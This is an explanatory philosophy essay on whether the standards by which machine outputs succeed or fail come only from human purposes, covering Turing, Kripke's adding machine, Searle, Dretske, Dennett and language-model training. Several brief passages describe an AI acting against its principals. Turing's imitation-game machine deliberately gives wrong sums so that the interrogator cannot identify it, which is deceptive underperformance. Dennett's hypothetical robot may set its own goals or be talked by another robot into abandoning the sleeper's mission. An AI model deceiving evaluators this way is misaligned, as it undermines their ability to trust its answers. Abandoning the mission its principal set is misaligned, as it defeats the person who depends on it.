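# Whether the success and failure criteria for machine outputs can be grounded in anything other than human purposes

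## What does it mean for a machine's output to succeed or fail?

A machine's output can succeed by one standard and fail by another. A chess program that loses a game has failed if its owner wanted it to win, but has succeeded if its owner wanted the child playing against it to win. The moves and electronics are the same in both cases, but the success condition, or standard, is different. A success condition is what must be true for an output to count as successful. People apply such standards to calculators, chess programs and language models, the programs that produce text in products such as ChatGPT. Philosophers disagree about where the standards come from. Some hold that people always supply them. Others hold that some standards come from a machine's training, from facts about the world, or from the way certain systems keep themselves in existence.

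Some chess programs aim at something other than winning. ChessBase's *Friend mode*, a help page for the program Fritz, describes a setting that adjusts the program's strength to the user's, so that the user has "a genuine chance to win". *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes ALLIE, a program designed to win about half its games against players of any strength. A version that won every game would fail by this standard, however good its moves. Several versions played 7,483 online games against 2,412 people, and the best came within 49 points of its opponents on average on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, which runs from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals.

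### Turing's two kinds of error

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) thought that the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning comes from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion can arise only when the machine's output signals have some meaning, as when a machine types out a false equation or a false English sentence.

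If a calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2 because a circuit is damaged, there is an error of functioning. There is also an error of conclusion, because the display, read as arithmetic, is false. Either error can occur without the other. If the designer drew the adding circuit wrongly and the factory built it exactly as drawn, nothing is broken, but 2 + 2 = 5 is still false. A calculator with its display stuck on 4 is broken, but it gives the right answer for 2 + 2. If a theatre company wants a glowing 5 on a stage prop, nobody is reading the display as arithmetic, so there is no error of conclusion, whatever the state of the circuit.

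Turing's extreme example was a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1" over and over, yet might be in perfect working order. A less perverse example is a machine with a sound method of drawing general conclusions from observations, which will sometimes reach a false conclusion even though neither the machine nor its method is faulty.

Many programs return the wrong output even though the computer carries out every instruction correctly. In *On malfunctioning software*, for example, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) discuss a short program for computing factorials (the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6). In one faulty version they consider, the program adds at the step where it should multiply, so it returns 7 when given 3.

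Under Turing's definition, errors of functioning, like errors of conclusion, depend on a standard as well as on physical facts. A damaged calculator obeys the same laws of physics as a sound one, and it counts as faulty because its behaviour departs from a design. For errors of conclusion, the standard comes from the meaning of the output. Turing wrote only that "some meaning is attached" to the signals. He did not say who or what has to attach it, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

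Turing also described a case in which a false answer succeeds. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Perfect arithmetic would reveal the machine, so Turing expected its programmers to have it make mistakes on purpose. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but the wrong answer may succeed in the game because it makes a machine harder to identify.

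### Choice, satisfaction and ownership

Arguments about whether people supply the standard for a machine's output often confuse three questions. The first is who or what made this the standard, which this report calls choice. The second is what determines whether the output meets the standard, which it calls satisfaction. The third is whose failure it is when the output falls short, which it calls ownership. This three-part division is the report's own. Several philosophers in the dispute draw one or another of these distinctions, but they do not use the three labels as a set.

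A parent who wants a child to win at chess makes the choice by switching on an easy setting. Satisfaction of that goal depends on the rules of chess and the position on the board. If the program's king is in check and has no legal escape, the child has won, and the parent's wishes cannot turn any other position into checkmate. As for ownership, if the program wins anyway and the child is upset, most people would blame the parent for picking the wrong level, or perhaps the company, before they blamed the program.

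Even if a person chose the standard for a machine's output, it doesn't follow that a person decides whether the output meets it. It also doesn't follow that a standard is independent of people just because no person decides whether an output meets it. For example, arithmetic determines that 2 + 2 is not 5, but it doesn't determine that a calculator is supposed to add.

Floridi and colleagues take the ordinary engineering view that an artefact's specification and design determine what counts as correct behaviour. Sometimes the maker states the standard explicitly. *Ailed* (2026) describes a chess engine deliberately built with human-like lapses, and warns that it is not an engine in the usual sense "and shouldn't be evaluated as one". But the user's purposes matter too. Floridi and colleagues trace complaints of malfunction to gaps between the function the designer intended and the user's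 purpose. (In what follows, a purpose is an end that an agent has; an assigned function is one that a thing has because someone designed it or uses it for that.) A user's own purposes can also conflict. ChessBase's *Intelligent mistakes* recalls a Fritz owner who seemed upset when the program beat him and equally upset when he won, because then the program had "made mistakes".

Ownership is the most contested of the three. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, takes up Turing's distinction and argues that, strictly speaking, a computer never computes wrongly. He starts from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's five standards for judging a computation: what the designer intended, what the blueprint specifies, what the factory built, whether the programming was correct, and whether the user used the machine correctly. Dewhurst argues that in four of these cases the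 mistake belongs to the designer, manufacturer, programmer or user.

The remaining case is a physical breakdown in the machine. Dewhurst's example is an AND gate, a small circuit that switches its output on only when both of its inputs are on. Suppose its sensitivity to voltage drifts, so that it now switches on when either input is on. On his account the gate is faulty hardware but still computes correctly, because a circuit follows a rule simply by responding as its present structure makes it respond. Piccinini treats a gate that has the function of AND but does something else as a clear case of miscomputation. They disagree about whether the gate keeps its original function after its structure has changed. Either way, the person reading the result has a wrong answer. Dewhurst's argument places the fault in the hardware instead of the computation, but it doesn't change the standard that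 the result fails to meet.

### What outputs are about

An equation on a display can be false only if the marks stand for numbers. Philosophers call this property of standing for something, or being directed at something, intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. The term has little to do with intending in the everyday sense. Intentionality matters for success and failure because what a statement is about helps determine what would make it false.

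Many philosophers distinguish derived intentionality from original (or "intrinsic") intentionality. Derived intentionality is aboutness that comes from an interpreter or user, as a written word's does. Original intentionality does not come from an interpreter or user, and on the traditional picture human thoughts have it. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the distinction with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for their own use. If someone loads the encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think a person was answering. On the traditional picture, the answers still get their aboutness from the people who use the device.

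Dennett and Haugeland then turn to a chess computer, a harder case. Some of its internal states represent the position on the board, and it has a goal of sorts, which is to beat its opponent. On the traditional picture, that goal is derived too, because the machine is still a tool or a toy. Dennett and Haugeland report this view without endorsing it. They call it persuasive but "not really an argument", and on the approach they find most promising, not even human mental states have original intentionality.

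In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) applies the traditional picture to current language models. A person who thinks there is a dog in a yard when there is none is mistaken. Keshet says that a thermometer that shows 22 °C when the air is colder is "not mistaken but malfunctioning", because the reading is about temperature only for the people who read it. He accepts that people can judge a language model's outputs as correct or incorrect, but denies that the model owns them, because he thinks it makes no commitment that it could later stand by or take back. In Turing's terms, the thermometer's reading could still be an error of conclusion, because it has a meaning and is false. Keshet's contrast between being mistaken and malfunctioning is mainly about whose error it is.

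If a machine's symbols have only borrowed meaning, what would it take for them to have meaning of their own? Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave this question its standard form by asking how the meaning of a program's symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He had in mind the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol, or an internal state, to the thing in the world that it stands for.

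Harnad illustrated the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each word she looks up is defined in characters she cannot read, and looking those up leads endlessly to more of the same. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible if she already had a first language. Codebreakers and scholars of dead languages do something similar by drawing on a language they already know and their knowledge of the world that people write about. He thought it would be impossible if she had no language and had to learn Chinese as her first from the dictionary alone, and he considered this case the closer parallel to a machine that has only symbols.

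The usual reply in 1990 was that symbols get their meaning from connecting the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is almost the whole problem. He proposed tying the most basic symbols to the senses. A system would learn to detect the sensory features that reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" would name that category. Higher-level symbols would get their meaning from combinations of the basic ones.

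### Training a language model

Language models seem to be in much the same position as the learner with the dictionary, since most of what they learn from is text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates Harnad's question for these models. Whether the problem carries over depends partly on how they come to produce the words they do.

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and, from the tokens so far, calculates how probable every possible next token is. To write a reply, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

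The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers have the model predict the next token of existing text, over hundreds of billions of words. The training software compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same procedure to chess, training ALLIE on 91 million games between human players, with moves in place of tokens. If a player blundered away a queen in one of those games, the blunder counted as the correct prediction.

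Pre-training produces a model that continues text plausibly. Fine-tuning trains it further towards behaviour its developers prefer, such as answering questions helpfully. It often relies on a reward, a number that the training pushes the model to increase. Turing described the principle in 1950, proposing a machine in which whatever leads to a reward signal becomes more likely to happen again and whatever leads to a punishment signal becomes less likely to. He added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine", and neither does the reward in a modern system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings of the model's answers.

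When a user asks for the capital of Poland and the model answers "Warsaw", the answer might be judged against at least three things: the texts the model learned from, the ratings that shaped it afterwards, and the user's wish to know the capital.

### The two views

According to the first view, nothing in the machine itself makes one output right and another wrong. A calculator's circuits obey the same physical laws whether the display shows 4 or 5 for 2 + 2. If a chess program's owner decides they want it to lose, a lost game becomes a success, even though the program hasn't changed. On this view, an output succeeds or fails only because somebody designed, trained, used or interpreted the machine with some purpose in mind. The view also applies to the meaning of a machine's words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have a definite meaning only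 if a speaker has certain intentions, including some that the speaker could not put into words. If models have no such intentions, then whatever links their tokens to things in the world, such as "Warsaw" to the city, comes from people.

Supporters of the rival view can accept all this for calculators but deny that it holds in general. Nobody designed the human heart, yet a heart that stops pumping has failed. Hearts exist because pumping kept their owners' ancestors alive, so pumping is their selected function, meaning the effect that explains why a thing was kept or copied. Training also keeps some of a model's internal states and discards others. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when training favours a state because it tracks some feature of the world, the outputs that depend on that state can be about that feature whether or not anyone interprets them, though they do not claim that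 the model understands anything. Other versions of the view appeal to standards outside training. A proof with a gap is invalid whoever asked for it, and a system that has to keep itself going can fail at that even if nobody wanted it to succeed.

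## Why hold that people set the standard?

The argument for the first view starts from what a machine's output physically is. In numbered steps, it goes:

1. A machine's output is a physical event, such as a pattern of lit segments on a display.
2. Physics alone does not divide physical events into successes and failures.
3. For machines, the division comes from the people who design them, rate their outputs or use them.
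4. An output has a meaning, or serves a goal, only if there is a standard by which it can succeed or fail.
5. So people supply whatever links a machine's outputs to meanings and goals.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, although some philosophers think it leaves something out. John Haugeland held that people can understand a computer as executing a program only if they take its processor to respond to the instructions as meaningful. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), first published in 2009, argues, against Haugeland, that a computer does not literally follow rules, because following a rule requires understanding it. Engineers build the machine so that ordinary causes produce what people call "carrying out a program". People may describe some of its states as symbols, but the description does not affect how the machine works.

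Saul Kripke defended the second premise for computing machines and named the designer as the source of the standard. John Searle defended both the second and the third, and extended them from machines to everything that has a function, even hearts. Fred Dretske accepted the third premise for gauges and calculators but thought that some other systems have functions of their own. Krzanowski (2025) supports the fourth premise in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, arguing that to represent something is to be open to being correct or incorrect about it, so meaning always involves a standard. The same holds for goals, since one can reach or miss a goal.

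### Kripke's adder

Kripke published his argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), mostly in one long footnote, and developed it in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs it from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that what matters about a mental state, as with a state of a running program, is what it does, not what it is made of. But his argument is primarily about machines.

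Suppose someone finds an adding machine with no manual and no maker's name. So far it has received only numbers below 57, and it has shown the right sum every time. The finder naturally concludes that it adds. Kripke invented a rival function, quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* defines it as the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. The finder now enters 68 + 57. The last two rows of the table show two possible outcomes.

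| Input | Display | If the program is addition | If the program is quaddition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | correct | correct |
| 12 + 10 | 22 | correct | correct |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | correct | correct |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | correct | malfunction |
| 68 + 57 | 5 | malfunction | correct |

The machine's record up to 56 + 56 fits both functions. A longer record would rule out this version of quaddition, but not every function of the same type. The machine will wear out after finitely many sums, and some function will match all of them and differ from addition after that. Burgess gives the example of "nultiplication", which yields the ordinary product of two numbers below N and zero otherwise. N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe and, Burgess supposes, than any number anyone will ever multiply.

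Kripke can grant that an engineer who opened the case and studied the circuits could work out what the machine will do with 68 + 57 before anybody enters it. Suppose she discovers that large sums make a component overheat, and that the display will then show 5. She can predict the 5, but she still has no reason to call it a breakdown in an adding machine instead of the proper output of a quadding machine. Kripke pointed out that a programmer might deliberately exploit the fact that wires melt or gears slip, so that a machine that is broken for one person works perfectly for another. A reader commenting on Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) gave the everyday example of fuses, which people design to blow.

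A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, so the full description is "malfunctioning, considered as an implementation of program P". This is Kripke's answer to the proposal that a machine computes whatever function it would compute if nothing went wrong, and Burgess calls it the most crucial point in the whole discussion. Someone could detect overheating just by examining the machine, but to detect a malfunction they must also know the program. Once someone names the program, there may well be a physical fact about whether the machine departs from it. If nothing went wrong, the machine would show 125 if the program were addition and 5 if it were quaddition. The appeal to ideal conditions therefore cannot reveal which program it is, because we must already know the program to say what counts as going wrong.

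Kripke concluded that malfunction is well defined only relative to the program that the designer stipulated. If a machine fell from the sky, nothing would determine whether it was malfunctioning. For example, a circuit that adds 2 to 23 and shows 1 works correctly in a 24-hour clock, where two hours after 23:00 is 01:00, but not in a cash register. People seldom notice this problem because they know, at least roughly, what the makers of their machines had in mind.

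Gandon writes in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise* (2019) that Kripke traced the confusion to the word "machine", which can mean either an abstract program or a physical thing made of metal and wires. An abstract program for addition cannot give 5 for 68 + 57, but a physical machine can. Gandon doubts that Wittgenstein, whose remarks inspired Kripke, had computers in mind. He thinks Wittgenstein was drawing on kinematics, a branch of engineering that treats the parts of a mechanism as perfectly rigid. But Gandon accepts the contrast between the ideal machine and the real one, and he cites Wittgenstein's 1930 remark about a mechanism that "the machine has not committed itself to anything."

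Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of computing a function needs only a minor addition to escape the circle. One way to try this is to list normal operating conditions in purely physical terms, such as a range of temperatures and voltages, and say that the machine computes whatever function it would compute within them. Kripke discussed a similar move for people who add and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that nobody knows what someone would do if their brain were enlarged enough to handle enormous numbers; the person might go insane. This objection is weaker for a pocket calculator, because engineers can predict quite well how it will behave under specified conditions. But somebody still has to pick the conditions. If a machine shows sums at 20 °C and 5s at 90 °C, it adds in one range and quadds in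 the other, and the manufacturer's data sheet determines that 20 °C is normal.

Burgess considers another possible source for the standard besides human purposes, based on the work of David Lewis. Some functions may be more natural than others, independently of human interests, in the way that a crystal has planes along which it splits. If addition is more natural than quaddition, a machine whose record fits both might count as adding. Burgess finds this hard to believe. Even if it is true, it might determine only the best description of what a machine does, and the machine's maker may have wanted something less natural. The chess engine in *Ailed*, for example, was built to have lapses, so they aren't malfunctions even if flawless chess would be a more natural function.

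Kripke's argument therefore strongly supports the second premise, but its support for the third is weaker. It shows that something besides the machine's physics has to select the program. For ordinary machines, a designer's intention is the obvious candidate, but the argument doesn't rule out others. Kripke's sceptic also asks what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", and the same doubt applies to the designer's intention. Daniel Dennett, too, argues that human purposes are no more original than a machine's.

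### Searle on functions and symbols

Searle went further than Kripke. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he distinguished features that don't depend on what anyone thinks, such as mass, from features that exist only relative to people who observe or use a thing, such as being a screwdriver. He counted all functions as observer-relative, including biological ones. Hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, but Searle argued that when we call pumping the heart's function, we judge it by a value that people bring, that survival matters. On his view, if people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump.

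This claim is much more contentious than the one about screwdrivers. Pumping, unlike thumping, helps explain why there are hearts, whatever people value. Searle replied that natural selection provides a causal history but no "supposed to". Burgess similarly writes that Darwinians can say what the heart does, but not what it is for. The disagreement is over whether an explanation of why something exists can ever amount to a standard for it. If it can, the second premise may still be true of physics, but it no longer follows that people are the only remaining source of standards.

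In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle applied the same thought to computation, arguing that no voltage is a 0 or a 1 in itself. On the textbook definition of computation, he claimed, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the structure of the program. He conceded that a stricter definition might rule out the wall, for example by requiring the right causal links between states, so that a different input would have made the system behave differently. But he thought the deeper problem would remain, because even a real computer's states are symbols only for somebody who treats them as symbols.

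The stricter definition still leaves some choices open. Suppose a logic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If engineers read high as 1 and low as 0, the gate computes AND. If they read high as 0 and low as 1, its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. The gate's causal structure is the same under both readings. Its physics rules out some readings, unlike the wall's, but doesn't favour either of these two.

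Searle is better known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating characters. People outside take the answers for those of a fluent speaker, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because a program works only with the shapes of symbols. Some critics reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. The thought experiment is mainly about whether the meaning belongs to the system rather than whether the answers are correct, since an answer that gives the wrong capital of Poland is false whoever or whatever understands it. A later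 thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on an undersea cable makes a similar case about learning from text. Burgess distinguishes the Chinese Room, which is meant to show that syntax does not determine semantics, from the argument about the wall, which is meant to show that physics does not determine syntax.

### Dretske on gauges and senses

Dretske agreed with much of this about computers. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), he denied that computers even add and subtract. People use them to add, he argued, but what the symbols mean to people doesn't affect how the machine manipulates them. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), however, he classified representational systems by where their functions come from, and he allowed for systems whose functions don't depend on people.

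Some representations are purely conventional. Someone describing a basketball play might put coins and popcorn on a table and let each piece stand for a player. The pieces have no natural connection with the players, so the speaker has to decide what each one stands for and where it goes.

Gauges are only partly conventional. The needle of a car's fuel gauge would move with the amount of fuel in the tank even if everyone forgot what it was for. But it also moves with the current in its wire and with the weight of the tank pulling on its bolts. Its reading is about fuel instead of current or weight because people give the gauge the job of indicating fuel. That job also makes error possible. If the needle sticks at "full", its position no longer carries any information about the fuel, but it still misrepresents an empty tank as a full one because its job is to indicate fuel.

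An animal's senses also carry information about its surroundings. Dretske thought that evolution or learning could give an internal indicator the function of carrying a particular piece of information, without anyone assigning it. Such systems can misrepresent things by a standard that no person set.

On Dretske's view, the third premise is true of a calculator because people assigned jobs to its internal states, as they did to the needle of a fuel gauge, not because it is made of silicon or was built by people. This leaves open whether a language model belongs in the same category, since its developers chose its training procedure but didn't assign a job to each of its internal states.

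### Malfunction without a designer

Kripke wrote about designers, but a thing can fail to do its job even if it has no designer. If someone props up a window with a fallen branch and the branch snaps, it has failed, although nobody designed it. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation allows for cases like this. He says a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its states according to a rule, and a thing has a function when it makes a stable contribution to the goals of organisms. Those goals include survival and reproduction, which organisms have whether or not they want anything, and also the things that people and other animals want.

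If brains compute, as Piccinini thinks, then damage to a brain can cause a miscomputation even if no designer or user has set a standard for it. A calculator, by contrast, contributes nothing to its own survival, and adding correctly matters only because people want sums. Piccinini's account therefore removes the designer from the third premise, but people still set the standard for present-day calculators.

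In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo lists three tests for an account of physical computation. It should not imply that everything computes, it should distinguish correct computation from miscomputation, and it should fit how scientists use the idea. He considers the mechanistic view well placed to pass all three. He argues against perspectivalism, which holds roughly that what a system computes depends partly on the perspective of the person describing it. He attributes this view to Paul Schweizer and to Joe Dewhurst, who claims that computers never compute wrongly. If perspectivalism is right, Searle's conclusion about computers extends to any computing that brains do.

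Dewhurst's claim about computers developed from a narrower one. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero had included certain design errors in their taxonomy of miscomputation. Dewhurst replied in *Mechanistic miscomputation* that a mistake by an outsider, such as a programmer, cannot make a mechanism in proper physical working order miscompute.

That is a sensible way to separate a programmer's mistakes from a computer's, but it relies on the idea of proper physical working order, and Kripke's question applies to that too. Dewhurst's drifted AND gate is faulty only compared with its original specification, or with what the rest of the circuit requires of it. Neither Piccinini nor Dewhurst derives malfunction from physics alone. Piccinini adds the goals of organisms, and Dewhurst needs some prior notion of sound hardware. Their dispute therefore doesn't undermine the second premise. Piccinini's account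 does, however, challenge the assumption that what must be added to physics is always a human purpose.

### Is the third premise true by definition?

Baker (2009) points out in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that some things could not exist in a world without beings with attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Such a world could contain marks on paper but no signatures, and bodily movements but no dance steps. If "calculator" is a word like "signature", nothing in that world could be a calculator, and people set the standard for calculators by definition.

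But a definition only settles what to call things. A box with the same circuits as a calculator could still exist in that world, and refusing to call it a calculator would not show that no standard applied to it. The same is true of a trained network. If "machine" means something whose standards all come from people, the third premise holds, but then the question is whether language models are machines in that sense.

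As a factual claim, the premise is very plausible for calculators, because people clearly wanted sums and it's hard to find anything else that would make 4 the right output. It is less obvious for other systems. The argument needs all the standards for a machine's outputs to come from people, not just some. A guide dog has to stop at kerbs because its trainers want it to, but it doesn't follow that they set the standard by which its eyes work well or badly. Nor does a standard belong to people just because they brought it about. Breeders may be the reason a dog exists, but that doesn't make its hunger one of their goals.

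Krzanowski and Keshet both defend the premise for language models. Krzanowski imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and has a goal, but the signs mean something only to Egyptologists. Krzanowski concludes that being conscious would not be enough for a language model to mean anything by its words. Training pushes the model to predict text, and he thinks RLHF may refine the results but does not give it thoughts about anything. Keshet likewise stresses that the training objective reflects statistical regularities in how language is used and does not represent what would make a sentence true.

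The copying example is a good argument against the idea that consciousness is sufficient for meaning, which is all that Krzanowski explicitly claims for it. It doesn't show that people must supply every standard. A copier who leaves out a sign has made a copying mistake, even if the signs mean nothing to the copier and no one else can read them. This standard comes from the copier's own goal, so it still comes from a person. But it shows that a standard for producing symbols can be separate from what the symbols mean, and a model could in principle have one without the other.

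Krzanowski also allows that it is logically possible for a sufficiently complex organisation to give rise to its own standards. But he claims that nobody has explained how, and that current models lack a mechanism for it. Keshet's argument similarly rests on how current models work, including their training objective and how they select tokens. For both, then, the third premise is a claim about particular systems, and an account of how training produces a standard could overturn it.

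The premise also groups designers, raters and users together, as if they agreed. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends Kripke's argument to physical computers. In a note, he asks which user gets to stipulate what a given computer is doing, and what that user would have to know, but he doesn't answer. The question hardly matters for a pocket calculator, since almost everyone wants the same thing from it. But a language model's developer may want it to be helpful, while a rater prefers confident answers and a user wants the truth. A defender of the first view can say that each brings a separate standard, but can then no longer use Kripke's solution, in which a single designer stipulates a single program.

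### Who decides whether the standard is met?

Even if people choose every standard, they don't also decide which outputs meet it. A parent who picks an easy chess level doesn't decide what counts as checkmate. Similarly, the designer of an adding machine can make its plus key stand for quaddition, a function that gives 5 for 68 and 57, but she cannot make the sum of 68 and 57 equal 5.

Searle would agree, even though he thought all functions depend on observers. He insisted that statements about observer-relative things can be objectively true or false. A piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money, but someone who thinks a supermarket receipt is a banknote is wrong. Similarly, people's purposes make an object a screwdriver, but the shape and strength of the metal determine whether it will turn a particular screw.

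Meeting a standard also differs from passing somebody's check. *Computational Intention* notes that running a program to test it also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, so a wrong result could come from a fault in any of them. Some of these parts can be proved correct, but some physical remainder always needs testing. A correct program can therefore fail a test because of a faulty chip, and a faulty program can pass because nobody tried the input that would have exposed it. The tester's verdict does not change whether the program is correct in either case.

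For some standards, however, people's reactions determine whether an output succeeds. If a comedian asks a language model for a joke that will make tonight's audience laugh, the joke succeeds only if they laugh. If a company wants answers that its raters will score highly, a highly scored answer succeeds even if it is false. The same answer fails a user who wanted to know the capital of Poland, despite its high score.

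## Are human purposes an exception?

Human purposes also have an origin, though supporters of the first view trace a machine's standards back only as far as people. People want food and company largely because ancestors who wanted these things left more descendants. If a standard counts as borrowed whenever it came from something else, then people's standards are borrowed too, from natural selection.

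Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this reply in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). It began with a discussion of how misrepresentation is possible, in which he offered a vending machine's coin tester as a simple example. Jerry Fodor immediately called the example irrelevant because he agreed with Searle that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett, who had assumed that Fodor was on his side against Searle, now concluded that Fodor, Searle, Dretske and Kripke, despite their differences, all exempted human minds from what they said about coin testers.

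### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett calls his coin detector a "two-bitser", after the American slang for a quarter. A US quarter puts it into a physical state that he labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. It sometimes rejects a good quarter or accepts a metal slug by mistake. Physics can explain why certain slugs put it into state Q just as well as it can explain why quarters do, so the laws of physics don't make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs. According to Dennett, only the shared intentions of its designers, owners and users do that.

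Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Vending machines cannot distinguish the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device therefore accepts both. In a Panamanian drinks machine, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is an error. In the United States it was the other way round, although nothing inside the device has changed.

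To examine when the standard changes, Dennett imagines that the device has served for ten years in the United States and that its counter stands at 1,435,792 when it receives its first Panamanian coin. It might be correctly detecting a quarter-balboa or mistakenly detecting a quarter. Dennett's answer depends on how the device got to Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct, even if nobody reset the counter. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody notices its usefulness and starts using it.

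Dennett expected his opponents to accept all this, since the device is only an artefact, but they disagree with him about people. Suppose Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose he is then moved, without his knowledge, to a planet with "schmorses", which look just like horses but are a different species. When he sees one, is he wrongly thinking that it is a horse, or rightly thinking that it is a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality say that Jones's state of mind has a definite content (unless the move has scrambled it), however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks there need be no hidden fact about what Jones's state means, any more than there is about the coin detector's.

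### The robot that guards a sleeper

Comparing Jones with a coin detector may seem unfair because the detector is so simple, so Dennett describes a much more capable machine. In his example, someone wants to experience the 25th century and can only do so by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than 400 years, and the sleeper cannot count on distant descendants to provide them. One solution, which Dennett compares to a plant, is a fixed installation in a well-chosen place, but it could not move if somebody decided to build a freeway there. The other, which he compares to an animal, is a giant robot that carries the capsule around, finds energy and avoids danger.

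Since the sleeper can't steer, the robot has to work out its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with other robots for energy and water, or form alliances with them. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may be foolish or take a century to pursue. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission for a different one. Dennett also supposes that it can monitor and report on its own internal states, and that it would do well in Turing's imitation game.

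If artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, because its goals all come from the person sleeping in the capsule. Dennett argues that anyone who accepts this must say the same about people. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes cannot react to events as they happen, but natural selection has produced bodies and brains that can. On this view, people are survival machines for their genes as the robot is for the sleeper. People can also pursue ends that do nothing for their genes, for example by taking a vow of celibacy, just as the robot can abandon its mission. Dennett concludes that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than a shopping list on paper.

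Dretske, whose view of gauges and senses allowed some functions that nobody assigned, made a partial concession, writing to Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning from its surroundings but could not have it when first created. Dennett answered that if learning can do this within one lifetime, natural selection can do it over many. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, though it has had no time to learn why. He also repeated Fodor's objection that nothing marks the point where learning ends and errors begin to count. Even if Dennett is right about cuckoos, Dretske's concession allows a machine that people built for their own purposes to acquire standards that none of them gave it.

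### Does evolution have purposes to lend?

The obvious weak point in the comparison is that the sleeper has a purpose, to be alive in 2401, whereas genes and natural selection have none. If evolution has no purposes, human purposes can't derive from it in the way that a calculator's standard derives from its designer.

Searle held that human intentionality is intrinsic and that natural selection supplies no "supposed to". In a passage from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* reproduced as *John Searle on Naturalizing Content*, he wrote that Darwin's major contribution was to remove purpose from evolution. In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, Searle (2014) explains why the chain of derived meaning ends with people. Conscious beings create everything observer-relative, such as money, but consciousness does not itself depend on an observer. He regards it as a biological phenomenon like digestion.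 Natural selection helps explain why people can digest food, but it would be odd to say that their digestion is derived from evolution's digestion. If thoughts are similar, evolution can explain why people have them without being the source of their meaning.

Dennett accepted the biological facts behind this objection, writing that genes "could not be more stupid" and that natural selection represents nothing. He saw this as an advantage. If human purposes came from another mind, one would have to ask where that mind got its purposes, and natural selection ends the regress because it isn't a mind. He still thought natural selection could favour a design for one reason instead of another. Hearts, for example, spread because they circulated blood, not because of their rhythm, although nobody had that reason in mind.

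If Searle is right that evolution has no purposes, then human purposes are the exception the first view needs, but they also show that purposes can arise from a process that had none. Supporters of the first view can therefore no longer argue that a standard must always come from an earlier purpose, and they need another reason why a machine could not acquire standards of its own. Searle's reason is consciousness, which in his view computation alone cannot produce. That may be a good reason, but it is different from the complaint that somebody else installed the machine's goals, because it would count equally against a machine that nobody had designed. Searle also admitted that there is no adequate theory of how brains produce consciousness, which makes it hard to say what else could.

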